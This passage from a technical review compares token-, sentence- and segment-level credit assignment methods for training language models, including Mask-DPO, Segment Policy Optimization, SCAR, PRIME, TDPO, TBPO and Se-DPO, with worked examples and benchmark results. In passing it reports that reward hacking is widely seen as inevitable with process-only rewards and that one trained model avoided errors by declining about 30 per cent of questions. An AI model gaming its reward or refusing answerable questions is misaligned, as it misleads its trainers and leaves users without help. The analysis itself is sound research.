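Masking therefore added 9.1 points according to ANAH-v2 but only 2.1 according to FactScore. ANAH-v2 had also labelled the training data, so the model may have learned some of its quirks along with the facts. It also counts a sentence with no facts as correct, so a closing pleasantry can raise the score. With both evaluators, though, masking beat plain DPO, and plain DPO achieved about two-thirds of the total improvement.

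Plain DPO lost a few correct sentences and Mask-DPO gained 87, but these counts are too unstable to be strong evidence that masking protects correct material. When Gu and colleagues lowered the temperature, which controls how random the sampled training answers are, from 0.8 to 0.75, the number of correct sentences rose from 547.6 to 733, although the score barely changed. When they trained on two questions per topic instead of three, the number was 444.

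The source of the answers mattered more than the mask. On-policy data, which the model writes itself under the conditions in which it will later answer, worked far better than the alternatives. When the training answers came from another model, InternLM2-7B, the ANAH-v2 score reached only 59.43 per cent. In another test, Llama could read a reference document while writing the preferred answers but not the rejected ones. This should have produced better pairs, but the score fell to 39.43 per cent, below where it had started.

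### Fewer mistakes and fewer facts

The same model also wrote 183 biographies, a task outside its training data. Its FactScore rose from 30.29 to 39.39 per cent, but the number of correct facts per answer fell by 28 per cent, from 16.83 to 12.16. Incorrect facts fell further, from 31.57 to 15.24, and the total number of claims fell by 43 per cent. FactScore rose despite the loss of correct facts because it measures the proportion of claims that are correct, regardless of how many an answer contains.

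For example, when asked about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, the original model answered that it was made of greenstone and traditionally worn by women. The reference document supports both points, but the model's answer after training included neither. The new answer added that the pendant's exact purpose was not well documented, and it ended with a hope that the explanation had helped.

Mask-DPO's loss never directly penalizes a correct sentence, so the lost facts must have another cause, likely the rule for choosing pairs. An answer with three correct sentences out of three is preferred to one with nine out of ten, so training on these pairs can make the model say less. Lowering the probability of false claims can also make similar but true claims less likely, because the model uses the same weights for both.

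Masking may not have caused the loss, since Gu and colleagues did not report plain DPO's results on biographies. They did test FactTune, a DPO method that uses judgements of whole responses. It scored 37.97 per cent, only slightly less than Mask-DPO, and kept 15.93 correct facts per answer. FactTune also used a different annotator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of granularity. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that finer rewards protected correct facts better in this test.

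Other factuality training has had the same side effect. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), fine-tuning on selected answers raised precision, the share of claims that are correct, by an average of 10.9 points but cut detail by more than 25 per cent. GRPO with a reward that also counted detail and quality raised precision by 23.1 points over the original model and increased detail by 23 per cent. This approach changes what the reward measures and doesn't require finer credit, but it may not be reliable. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) retrained a GRPO method whose reward also favours more claims, using a reduced 400 steps. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on a second set of questions, about a tenth of the published gains, and detail fell. A model can also avoid mistakes by refusing to answer. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form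 QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a trained four-billion-parameter model declined about 30 per cent of the questions in one long-form test.

Mask-DPO also changed abilities unrelated to its labels. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.72 to 47.68 per cent, and two programming scores fell by 1 to 2.5 points. Scores rose by 1.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and by 5.1 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Gu and colleagues call these effects marginal, but a five-point fall on MATH seems large for training that targeted false sentences.

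Some of the spread was useful, because a method for improving factuality works only if training on one topic also changes answers about similar ones. Gu and colleagues showed this effect by training on only half of the topics at a time. Training on the half closest to the test topics, as measured by Llama's internal representations, gave an ANAH-v2 score of 73.43 per cent, while the more distant half gave 68.94 per cent. Two random halves differed by only about half a point.

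### Comparing alternatives for a single line

Mask-DPO raises the probability of sentences from one answer and lowers the probability of sentences from another, and these sentences usually follow different text. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Utterance to Vividity*, avoid this by sampling alternatives for one segment at a time. They trained models to translate film and television subtitles, where each line depends on the lines around it. For every line, the model wrote 15 candidate translations after the same preceding text, and a judge model scored how vivid they were. The method applies a DPO loss to a high-scoring and a low-scoring candidate, then moves on to the next line. It skips lines such as "Good morning", whose candidates are too similar.

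For English-to-Chinese translation, three judge models gave the trained system an average vividness score of 76.6, against 59.1 for the fine-tuned model it started from. Accuracy also rose, from 86.4 to 90.6. Human raters saw a smaller difference in vividness. They preferred the trained system in 38 per cent of comparisons and the fine-tuned model in 21 per cent, and called the rest ties.

### Segment Policy Optimization: estimating a segment's effect

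Sampled continuations make it possible to score a segment without anyone judging its content. Segment Policy Optimization stops at the segment's beginning, has the model finish the answer several times and records how often it succeeds. It does the same at the segment's end. The segment's advantage is the difference:

A = V(text after the segment) − V(text before the segment)

V is the success rate of the continuations. In the earlier example about four pens and a notebook, a correct multiplication raises the success rate from 62.5 to 80 per cent, so its advantage is +0.175. If the model then adds correctly, the last segment gets 1 − 0.8, or +0.20. If it adds incorrectly, the last segment gets −0.80 but the multiplication keeps its +0.175, whereas GRPO would have penalized both segments.

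In the successful case, the two advantages add up to 0.375, which is the final reward minus the initial success rate. The intermediate values cancel, as they do for DPO's token advantages. Segment-level credit therefore redistributes the total that a single response-level advantage would have assigned, as *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) shows for models that use tools.

The estimates are noisy. Guo and colleagues sample nine continuations at each boundary in their main experiment. In the multiplication example, the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.21, larger than the true advantage of 0.175, and roughly one advantage estimate in seven would have the wrong sign. Smaller segments make the problem worse, because each one usually changes the chance of success by less while the noise stays about the same. Guo and colleagues still found that four or nine continuations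 were enough for effective training, presumably because the errors average out over many updates.

*ForkGRPO* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of doubtful estimates by multiplying each difference Δ by Δ² / (Δ² + u), where u is an upper bound on the noise. With nine continuations and rewards of 0 or 1, u is about 0.056. An estimated advantage of +0.175 shrinks to +0.06, while one of −0.525, the average effect of a wrong multiplication, shrinks only to −0.44. The method also trains on the continuations themselves. It was tested on diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions. There it beat a response-level version of GRPO by an average of 0.75 points on four benchmarks.

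#### The chain version

Segment Policy Optimization has two versions. The chain version, for short answers, samples separate continuations at every segment boundary and discards them after computing the success rates. By default, it applies each segment's advantage only to uncertain tokens, those with a probability below 90 per cent. In one of the paper's examples, the model had to multiply 24 maple trees by $300 each but wrote 600 where it should have written 24, and the digit 6 was one of the uncertain tokens.

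Guo and colleagues trained RhoMath, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on GSM8K. The chain version reached 56.7 per cent, 11 points above GRPO and about six above PPO. Their ablations separate the effect of segment advantages from that of training only the uncertain tokens:

| Unit that receives an advantage | All tokens trained | Only uncertain tokens trained |
|---|---|---|
| Response (GRPO) | 45.7% | 53.6% |
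| Segment (chain version) | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Segment advantages add 9.3 points when both methods train every token, but 3.1 when both train only the uncertain ones. Applying the response's score only to uncertain tokens therefore achieves most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO without any segment rewards.

The ablations also suggest that very fine segments add little benefit here. Cutting after every second uncertain token was slightly better than cutting after every fifth, while cutting after every hundredth was much worse. Boundaries based on uncertain tokens also worked better than line breaks or fixed lengths, even though they required the fewest samples. With a seven-billion-parameter model on MATH, the chain version only matched VinePPO, though it used far fewer segments. VinePPO is an earlier method that estimates the value of each step in the same way but cuts at line breaks.

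#### The tree version

Sampling separate continuations takes too much compute when answers are long, so the tree version reuses them. From the question, the model writes six opening segments. It continues each one in six ways, then finishes each of those in six ways, which gives 216 complete answers. A segment's value is the average reward of all the answers that include it, and its advantage is that value minus the average value of all the segments that begin from the same text. That average is also the estimated value of the text before the segment, so the advantage is again the difference between the value after the segment and the value before it. Every segment with a non-zero advantage can be used for training.

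Guo and colleagues compared the tree version with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. On 500 MATH problems, the tree version scored 73.6 per cent against GRPO's 62.0 when answers were limited to about 2,000 tokens, and 82.8 against 75.2 with 4,000. With 32,000 tokens, the scores were nearly equal, at 84.8 and 84.0. The tree version therefore mainly taught the model to reach answers in fewer tokens rather than to solve more problems. It also trained only the uncertain tokens, while GRPO trained all of them, so segment advantages may not account for the whole difference.

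Checking only a few segments takes less compute. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a judge model propose the part of an agent's work that mattered most, then samples continuations from before and after it. If the success rate is higher after the segment, every token the agent wrote in it gets a bonus on top of its GRPO advantage. If not, the judge's proposal has no effect on training.

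### Learning segment scores from preferences

Success rates require an outcome that a program can check, which a conversation about Buddhism doesn't have. Yin and colleagues instead learn segment scores from ordinary preference pairs, without labeling the segments. Their reward model scores each segment of a response and averages the scores, and the Bradley–Terry loss compares the averages for the two responses. As with DPO's implicit token rewards, this training only partly determines the individual scores, since scores of 3 and −1 have the same average as scores of 1 and 1.

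During PPO training, the method divides each segment's reward equally among its tokens. Yin and colleagues trained Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, with different units of reward. They measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. Language models judged the responses on both benchmarks.

| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Characters per AlpacaEval response |
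|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO training | 18.89 | 25.1 | 1,473 |
| Response | 27.05 | 31.3 | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.8 | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.0 | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.82 | 27.2 | 1,940 |

Results did not consistently improve with smaller units. Sentence-level rewards did worse than whole-response rewards on AlpacaEval and produced the longest answers, while token-level rewards did worse than whole-response rewards on Arena-Hard. Yin and colleagues argue that token-level rewards are weak because a fragment of a word means little by itself. In their examples, the token-level reward model gave high scores to odd pieces of words and to a sentence's second repetition, while the segment-level model gave repeated sentences consistently low scores.

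The advantage of segment rewards also depended on how they were rescaled. PPO usually rescales rewards by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. Yin and colleagues estimated both separately for each position in the response, because typical segment scores change from beginning to end. Three simpler methods lowered the AlpacaEval score to between 17 and 20 per cent, well below the result for whole-response rewards.

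The method of spreading a segment's reward across its tokens also affected the results. If a ten-token segment scores −2, dividing the score equally gives each token −0.2, while copying it gives each token −2, for a total of −20. Copying shortened the average response to 1,795 characters and cut the Arena-Hard score to 23.0 per cent. Placing the whole reward on one token lengthened the average response to 2,666 characters, raised the Arena-Hard score to 39.1 and lowered the AlpacaEval score to 25.98. Results varied more among these versions, which all used the same unit of reward, than among the versions that used different units.

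### SCAR: dividing a score that already exists

Cao and colleagues divide the score from an ordinary reward model for whole responses using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the average change in the total when that member is added, taken over every possible order of adding the members one at a time.

Suppose segment A is "Apollo 11 landed safely" and segment B is "That was 1968". The reward model gives A alone a score of 4. It gives B alone a score of 1, because without A nothing shows that the year is wrong. Together they score 2, and an empty response scores 0.

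| Order in which segments are added | Change due to A | Change due to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| B, then A | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The two values add up to 2, the score of the complete response. SCAR gives each value as a reward at the last token of its segment. Since the rewards for any complete response still add up to its original score, the best possible policy stays the same. Credit assignment can change how quickly training approaches that policy and what the model is like if training stops before reaching it.

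A language model writes sentence A before sentence B, and in that order A adds 4 and B subtracts 2. The Shapley value also counts the reverse order, which never occurs during generation, so it gives A less credit because of the wrong year in B, even though A is correct. This is a reasonable way to divide credit for a finished text, but it is less clearly the right way to train the choices that produced it.

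The number of combinations doubles with every added segment, so SCAR uses an approximation that treats distant segments as blocks. It also has to score incomplete texts, made by replacing the missing segments with empty spaces. A reward model trained on complete responses may score these texts inaccurately. When Yin and colleagues used a response-level reward model to score segments directly, Phi3-mini's AlpacaEval score fell to 14.39 per cent, below its score before training. SCAR is less exposed to this problem because its shares must add up to the full score, but the individual shares still depend on the scores of incomplete texts.

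On summaries of Reddit posts, SCAR reached an average reward of 4.35, against 1.60 for ordinary RLHF and 1.68 when the score was spread evenly over the tokens. Training maximized this same reward, so the increase alone is weak evidence that the summaries improved. A separate judge model preferred SCAR's outputs to those from ordinary RLHF in 61.2 per cent of comparisons on the summaries and 56.3 per cent on general instructions. Per hour of computing on the summaries, token-level SCAR gained less reward than a method that distributes the score according to the reward model's attention weights, while phrase-level SCAR gained more than both that method and ordinary RLHF.

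### Process reward models

Developers often combine a process reward model's step scores with a reward for the final answer. They trained early process reward models on human judgments of every step in a solution. Because collecting these judgments is slow and expensive, they trained later ones on sampled continuations, labelling each step by whether the language model could still reach the right answer after it. Unlike Segment Policy Optimization, this approach trains a separate network to predict the outcome of the continuations, so it can score new responses without sampling more.

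Human step labels and labels estimated from continuations measure different things. If the second step of a solution contains a fatal mistake, a person can still mark the third step as valid, but continuations from the third step will mostly fail, so its estimated score will be low. Scoring each step by the change in success rate from the previous step removes most of the penalty for earlier mistakes.

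*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also describes implicit process reward models, which need no step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model to predict whether whole responses are correct. The score is defined like DPO's implicit reward, but with this separate model in place of the policy. A step's reward is the sum of the terms for its tokens, and *AgentRM* (2025) explains that these terms act as advantages. If three steps score +1.2, −2.0 and +0.3, the total is −0.5, which the sigmoid function converts into a 38 per cent chance that the answer is correct. Here too, the label for the whole answer constrains only the total.

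PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) uses such a model during reinforcement learning. The policy writes several responses to a question, and a checker marks the final answers. PRIME updates the implicit reward model with those marks, so that the model adapts as the policy's text changes, and then computes a process reward for each token. According to Wang and colleagues, it combines these with the outcome reward using a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each response with the average of the others. In the group of four answers about pens, the outcome reward would contribute 1 − 2/3, or about +0.33, for each correct response and 0 − 1, or −1, for the wrong one. The process rewards then vary between tokens within each response.

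*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) says that PRIME only works with outcomes that are simply right or wrong, and instead trains its own implicit model on pairs of better and worse attempts. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also removes the outcome labels, though it notes that many researchers regard reward hacking as inevitable when training relies on process rewards alone.

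An implicit model can be useful for ranking answers and still give much of its credit to the wrong steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that implicit models beat several alternatives on MATH, and that adding step labels didn't improve them further. But *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) tested the same kind of model on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds errors in reasoning, and it scored only 23.8 out of 100. When the test counted only the tokens in the current step, instead of everything up to that point, the score was 25.4.

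## Rewards for individual tokens

Producing a number for every token is easy, as implicit process reward models do, but where the numbers come from matters more. Some methods divide one judgement of the whole response among the tokens. The judgement fixes only the total, as with DPO's implicit rewards, so these methods need some assumption about each token's share. Others obtain new information about particular tokens, such as a person's marks on the faulty words, the success rates of continuations sampled before and after a token, or a known right answer.

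### PPO's value function

PPO's critic is the older route to token credit. It estimates V(sₜ), the reward that the policy can still expect after the text sₜ. If the only reward R arrives at the end, and we leave out the KL penalty, the estimated contribution of token t is

δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

For the last token it is R minus the critic's final estimate. PPO usually combines these differences into an advantage:

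Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, a token's credit depends only on the critic's estimates just before and just after it. At λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving R − V(sₜ), the actual outcome minus the critic's estimate just before the token.

In the Apollo 11 example, suppose the model gives the right year half the time, and the reward is 1 for a right year and 0 for a wrong one. The sampled answer says 1968. An accurate critic predicts 0.5 until the year appears and 0 afterwards. A slow critic predicts 0.5 before the year and 0.4 from then until the final reward of 0.

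| Critic | λ | "Apollo" (token 1) | "1968" (token 7) | "first" (token 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Accurate | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Slow | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

When λ = 0, an accurate critic puts the whole penalty on the wrong year, while the slow critic puts most of it on the harmless last word of the answer. Raising λ restores the penalty on the year but also penalizes every token before it. Developers often set λ near 0.95.

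Accurate estimates are hard to get because the critic never observes the quantity it has to predict. Each sampled response supplies only one outcome for each of its prefixes, and a long prefix may never occur again, so the critic has to generalize from similar texts. The correct values also shift during training because they depend on the policy, which keeps changing. And because credit is the difference between two estimates, errors can easily reverse its sign, as they can with sampled continuations. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) links PPO's instability and its need for many samples to the single reward at the end of a long response.

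A good critic can still give the correct multiplication a positive advantage in a failed answer about the pens and the notebook. Most of the newer methods below cannot, because they only reweight a judgement of the whole response and so keep its sign at every token.

### TDPO: a KL term at every position

DPO has no critic, and it restrains drift only through totals for whole responses. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a variant, TDPO, that measures drift at each position. For any prefix s, they look for the next-token distribution p that maximizes

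E[ A(s, z) ] − β KL( p(· | s) ‖ q(· | s) )

Here z is a token drawn from p, q is the reference model, and A(s, z) is the advantage of z if the reference model writes the rest. The solution resembles DPO's, but with a separate constant for each prefix:

p*(z | s) = q(z | s) · exp( Q(s, z) / β ) / Z(s)

Q(s, z) is the expected reward after choosing z. Rearranging gives

Q(s, z) = β log( p*(z | s) / q(z | s) ) + β log Z(s)

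DPO's constant cancels, but here the prefixes differ as soon as the responses diverge, so Z(s) stays in the comparison. Zeng and colleagues remove it by subtracting the value of the prefix, which is the average of Q over tokens drawn from the reference model. That average contains the same β log Z(s), and what remains is

A(s, z) = β log( p*(z | s) / q(z | s) ) + β KL( q(· | s) ‖ p*(· | s) )

Summed over a response, the first term is DPO's implicit reward. Let D(y) stand for the sum of the KL divergences along response y. If a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards, the probability that annotators prefer y⁺ becomes

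σ( r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻) − β [ D(y⁻) − D(y⁺) ] )

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Drift along the rejected response now raises the loss, but drift along the preferred response lowers it. There is little reason to encourage the second kind of drift, so a second version, TDPO₂, blocks the gradient through D(y⁺). It also multiplies the bracket by a constant α, which Zeng and colleagues set to 0.5 for most experiments.

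These KL terms run from the reference model to the policy, the reverse of the usual penalty. In the earlier example of a token cut from 20 per cent by a factor of 22,000, the usual divergence was only 0.22. In TDPO's direction, the divergence is 1.82, and a second cut by the same factor raises it to 3.82, because the token's log ratio is weighted by its 20 per cent probability under the reference model. TDPO can therefore resist extreme drops that DPO's constraint barely penalizes.

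Zeng and colleagues found such a problem when they trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews with DPO. Divergence grew much faster on the rejected responses than on the preferred ones, and the gap kept widening. TDPO₂ kept the two divergences closer together and reached a higher reward at the same divergence, but a large α made the reward hard to increase.

They also trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, scored accuracy against the responses annotators chose, and measured diversity by the entropy of 25 sampled responses.

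| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| DPO with the KL direction reversed | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| TDPO, first version | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.33 | 4.915 |

Reversing the KL direction in DPO recovers most of the diversity but lowers accuracy. TDPO avoids this drop in accuracy without using token rewards. It still gives every sampled token in the preferred response the same coefficient, and only its KL constraint works at the token level.

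### TGDPO: weights from an earlier DPO model

Zhu and colleagues vary the coefficients on the tokens' log-ratios. They first train an ordinary DPO model and record its implicit reward r̂ₜ for every token. They then train a second model with a DPO loss that multiplies each token's log-ratio by 1 + αr̂ₜ in the preferred response and by 1 − αr̂ₜ in the rejected one. With α = 0.5, a token with an implicit reward of +0.4 gets a weight of 1.2 in the preferred response or 0.8 in the rejected one.

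The weights have to stay positive, so under this formula the update still pushes up the probability of a token with a negative reward in a preferred response, but less strongly. *TGDPO* instead describes such a token as becoming less probable. The derivation also drops a term containing the constants Z(s), on the grounds that it doesn't depend on the policy. Dropping the term doesn't change the direction of the update for a single pair, but it does change how much each pair counts across a dataset.

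Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with TGDPO had a win rate of 43.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and 34.3 per cent on Arena-Hard, compared with 41.7 and 30.4 per cent with DPO. When training continued until the loss stopped falling, DPO's win rates dropped to 30.7 and 17.9 per cent, while TGDPO's did not change.

Zhu and colleagues then took the token rewards from a weaker DPO model, which scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval 2. The resulting TGDPO model scored 42.8 and 34.3, almost the same as before. They interpret this as robustness, but the scores would also be similar if the benefit came mainly from weighting tokens unevenly rather than from finding the right tokens. Shuffling the weights among the tokens would help distinguish these explanations, and a later study did this for GRPO.

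### TBPO: a preference at every position

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, object that TDPO and its relatives still model a preference between whole responses and merely spread it over the positions. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), models a preference between the two tokens at each position t:

P(y⁺ₜ preferred to y⁻ₜ) = σ( S(s⁺ₜ, y⁺ₜ) − S(s⁻ₜ, y⁻ₜ) )

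Here s⁺ₜ and s⁻ₜ are the texts before that position in the two responses. The score S can be either Q or the advantage, as TDPO defines them. With Q, the difference inside the brackets is

mₜ = β [ ρ⁺ₜ − ρ⁻ₜ ] + β [ log Z(s⁺ₜ) − log Z(s⁻ₜ) ]

where ρ is a token's log-ratio between policy and reference model. The second bracket corrects for the different prefixes. β log Z(s) measures how promising the text already is, so if the preferred response has opened well and the rejected one badly, part of the lead existed before either model chose its next token.

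Suppose the two prefixes differ by 2 points on this measure and the log-ratios are still zero. With the logistic loss, −log σ(mₜ), the correction lowers the weight on this comparison from 0.5 to 0.12, and training no longer credits the next token with a difference that came from earlier tokens. The variant TBPO-Q trains a small network to predict log Z. TBPO-A uses advantages, which replace Z with KL terms that can be computed from the two models' probabilities.

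The complete loss averages over positions up to the end of the shorter response, so the rest of the longer one has no direct effect. The experiments also used a different loss from the same mathematical family. With the reported settings, the weight on a comparison is (1 + e^(−mₜ)) / 4. It starts at 0.5, as in DPO, but never falls below 0.25, so training keeps pushing apart tokens that the model already ranks correctly.

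Nguyen and colleagues compared average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TBPO without the prefix correction | not tested | 68.37 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |

On Llama, the correction accounts for about 2 points of TBPO's 2.5-point lead over TDPO. TBPO's lead over DPO may partly reflect DPO's settings. Nguyen and colleagues ran DPO with β = 0.1, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by almost 7 points.

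Judge models also preferred TBPO's responses. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, Llama 3 70B gave TBPO-Q a win rate of 73 per cent against DPO and 66 per cent against TDPO. On 200 dialogue prompts, DeepSeek-V3 preferred TBPO-A's response to the dataset's own preferred response 96 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for DPO. The dataset's responses were easy to beat, since the model with only supervised fine-tuning won 86.5 per cent of the time. TBPO's responses were also shorter than those of the other methods.

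To measure diversity, Nguyen and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 100 prompts. TBPO had the best combination of high next-token entropy, varied vocabulary and low overlap between samples. TDPO and DPO both had lower entropy and more overlap, even though TDPO had shown a large entropy gain in the 2024 experiments.

The evidence on stability is thinner. *TokenRatio* claims an improvement, but its closest test of stability was to swap the preferred and rejected responses in 10 per cent of the training pairs. The Llama averages fell by about 2.9 points, to 67.5 for TBPO-Q and 67.6 for TBPO-A, slightly below TDPO's score with clean data. No other method was trained on the swapped pairs, so the test can't show that TBPO tolerates noise better than other methods.

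### Does every token of the better response win?

TBPO's loss treats the token from the preferred response as the winner at every position. In the two Apollo 11 answers that differ only in the year, the first six tokens are identical and follow identical text, so neither is better. At position 7, 1969 is better than 1968. The last three tokens are also identical, but they follow different years. Only one of the ten comparisons involves the preference that the model assumes.

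In this case the assumption does little harm, because the identical terms cancel and the prefix correction can offset much of what remains. But if the better answer begins with "Yes", every later token moves one place along, and the loss compares "Yes" with "Apollo", "was" with "1968" and "1969" with "Armstrong". The correction adjusts for how good the two prefixes are, but it can't make "1969" and "Armstrong" alternatives to each other. Two independently written answers are misaligned in this way almost from the start.

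TBPO's definition of the probability that one response beats another is also inconsistent. It multiplies the response's probabilities of winning at each token position. For two identical ten-token answers, each factor is 0.5, so the product is about 0.001 in either order. The probabilities for the two orders should add up to 1, but they add up to about 0.002. The product is the probability of winning at every position, and an annotator can prefer a response without preferring it at every position. Mask-DPO and TGDPO both assume instead that a preferred response can contain material that deserves less reinforcement or none.

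Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They present TBPO as a surrogate for preferences between partial responses, and don't claim that better local choices are always enough. The surrogate evidently works well on average. One possible reason is that a very large lead on a few tokens can make DPO's loss small, whereas TBPO has a separate loss at each position, so a large lead at one position doesn't lower the loss at the others. *TokenRatio* doesn't test that explanation or try matching tokens by meaning instead of position.

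### S2T-RLHF: from response to sentence to token

*S2T-RLHF* argues that if a judgement of a whole response is noisy, dividing it more finely may only spread the noise over smaller units. The method therefore divides the reward first among sentences and then within each one, because people tend to judge claims, instructions followed and refusals, which are roughly the size of a sentence.

The method estimates a sentence's influence by replacing it with several variants and recording how the reward model's score changes. It then sets each sentence's share of the reward with a rule from bargaining theory that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the sentences' estimated contributions. Logarithms fall steeply near zero, so the rule avoids giving any sentence almost no reward. Within each sentence, a small network assigns the tokens weights that add up to one, which it learns alongside the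 policy without token labels.

Suppose the Apollo 11 answer has a total score of 2 despite its mistake, and the sentence "That was 1968" gets a 30 per cent share, or 0.6. If the network gives the year a weight of 0.8 because it is the important word, "1968" receives +0.48, the largest reward in its sentence. The shares are always positive, so a false sentence can't get negative credit in a response that scores well. SCAR's Shapley values can be negative, and in the earlier example they gave the same sentence −0.5. In practice, S2T-RLHF applies its shares to a response-level advantage and clips the result, but a false sentence still can't get negative credit when that advantage is positive.

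The experiments used Gemma-2-9B, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, S2T-RLHF won 53 per cent of comparisons with ordinary RLHF and lost 36.5 per cent, and against SCAR it won 48 and lost 43. Comparisons with partial versions of the method make the case for sentence-level rewards less clear. The full method beat the sentence-only version by 54.5 to 35.4, a slightly wider margin than over ordinary RLHF, but beat the token-only version by only about 49 to 42. With a reward model as a second judge, the token-only version did slightly worse than the sentence-only one.

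So the case for sentences rests more on stability than on quality. *S2T-RLHF* reports that token-only division was more prone to problems early in training at aggressive settings. Its account of drift is less clear. In one set of training curves, the full method ends further from the reference model than the token-only version does, but when discussing results from three runs, the paper says the full method avoids the token-only version's larger drift.

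### Se-DPO: credit that changes during training

TGDPO fixes its token weights before the second round of training begins. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, recompute them at every step from the model's current state. The loss is

L = −log σ( Σ cₜ r̂ₜ over y⁺ − Σ cₜ r̂ₜ over y⁻ )

where r̂ₜ is the token's implicit reward and cₜ its credit. A tiny network sets the credit from two inputs: the size of the implicit reward, whatever its sign, and the entropy of the reference model's prediction at that position. Zhao and colleagues show that, to keep noise in the total as low as possible, credit should rise with the size of the true reward and fall with the noise in its estimate. High entropy serves as a sign of noise. The credits in each response average 1, and for roughly the first 4 per cent of training they are all equal to 1.

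The credits in *Se-DPO* are easier to defend as learned weights than as KL budgets, which is how the paper presents them. In the paper's account, a token with high credit has a smaller penalty βₜ and so may move further from the reference model. This doesn't quite fit the paper's formula for the reward, where βₜ multiplies the log-ratio. A smaller βₜ would therefore shrink the token's term in the loss, but the actual loss enlarges it.

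To see how stable such weights are, Zhao and colleagues tracked them on fixed responses during a run that used LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices instead of the full model. Of the fifth of tokens with the most credit early in training, only 33.6 per cent were still in the top fifth at the end, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. In a separate run of ordinary DPO, the overlap among tokens with the largest implicit rewards was 56 per cent.

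Zhao and colleagues conclude that fixed credit becomes outdated. Their result also raises doubt about what the credit measures, because the responses and the reasons for preferring them stayed the same and only the model changed. A score that changes this much probably reflects where the model is currently shifting more than which words decided the original judgement.

Se-DPO and TGDPO can even weight the same token in opposite ways. If a token in a preferred response has a large negative implicit reward, TGDPO lowers its weight, but Se-DPO's derivation implies that the weight should be high because the reward is large in magnitude. Both methods still beat DPO on two of their three benchmarks for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With pairs ranked by the reward model ArmoRM, DPO scored 40.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.2 on Arena-Hard, TGDPO scored 42.5 and 40.5, and Se-DPO scored 50.6 and 43.3.

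Despite its gains elsewhere, Se-DPO scored 6.9 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.2 for DPO and 7.9 for the model before training. A second version, with pairs ranked by another reward model, scored above 9 in writing and the humanities but 4.5 in reasoning, 4.6 in coding and 3.9 in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues give no such breakdown for DPO, so the source of the drop is uncertain. Responses also grew by about a fifth, though most of the AlpacaEval gain remained after adjusting for length.

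### DATC: credit from reward-model gradients

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model's gradients to estimate how its score would change if a different token were chosen. The method, DATC, keeps GRPO's advantage for the response and redistributes it across its tokens.

The reward model reads each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. One backward pass through the frozen model shows how the score would change if each embedding changed slightly. From this DATC estimates C(b), the gain from putting candidate token b at a position, relative to the policy's average choice there. It then estimates the effect on the score of making the sampled token yₜ more probable:

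dₜ = [ p(yₜ) C(yₜ) − Σ p(b)² C(b) ] / σ

The sum runs over all candidates, and σ is here the scale that GRPO uses to normalize rewards. If A is the response's advantage and T its length, the token's weight is

wₜ = T · exp( A dₜ / τ ) / Σₖ exp( A dₖ / τ )

and its new advantage is A wₜ. The constant τ controls how unevenly the method distributes the weights, which always average 1.

For example, suppose the policy is split evenly between 1968 and 1969, and the reward model's gradients give them C values of −1 and +1. With σ = 1, the sampled token 1968 gets d = −0.5. If d is zero for the other nine tokens, τ is 1 and the answer has an advantage of −1, the weight on 1968 is 1.55 and the others each get 0.94, so the wrong year takes more of the penalty. If the advantage is +1 instead, the weight on 1968 is 0.63, so the update still reinforces the wrong year, but less than the other tokens. The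 experiments used a rescaled version of d and allowed weights between 0.25 and 4.

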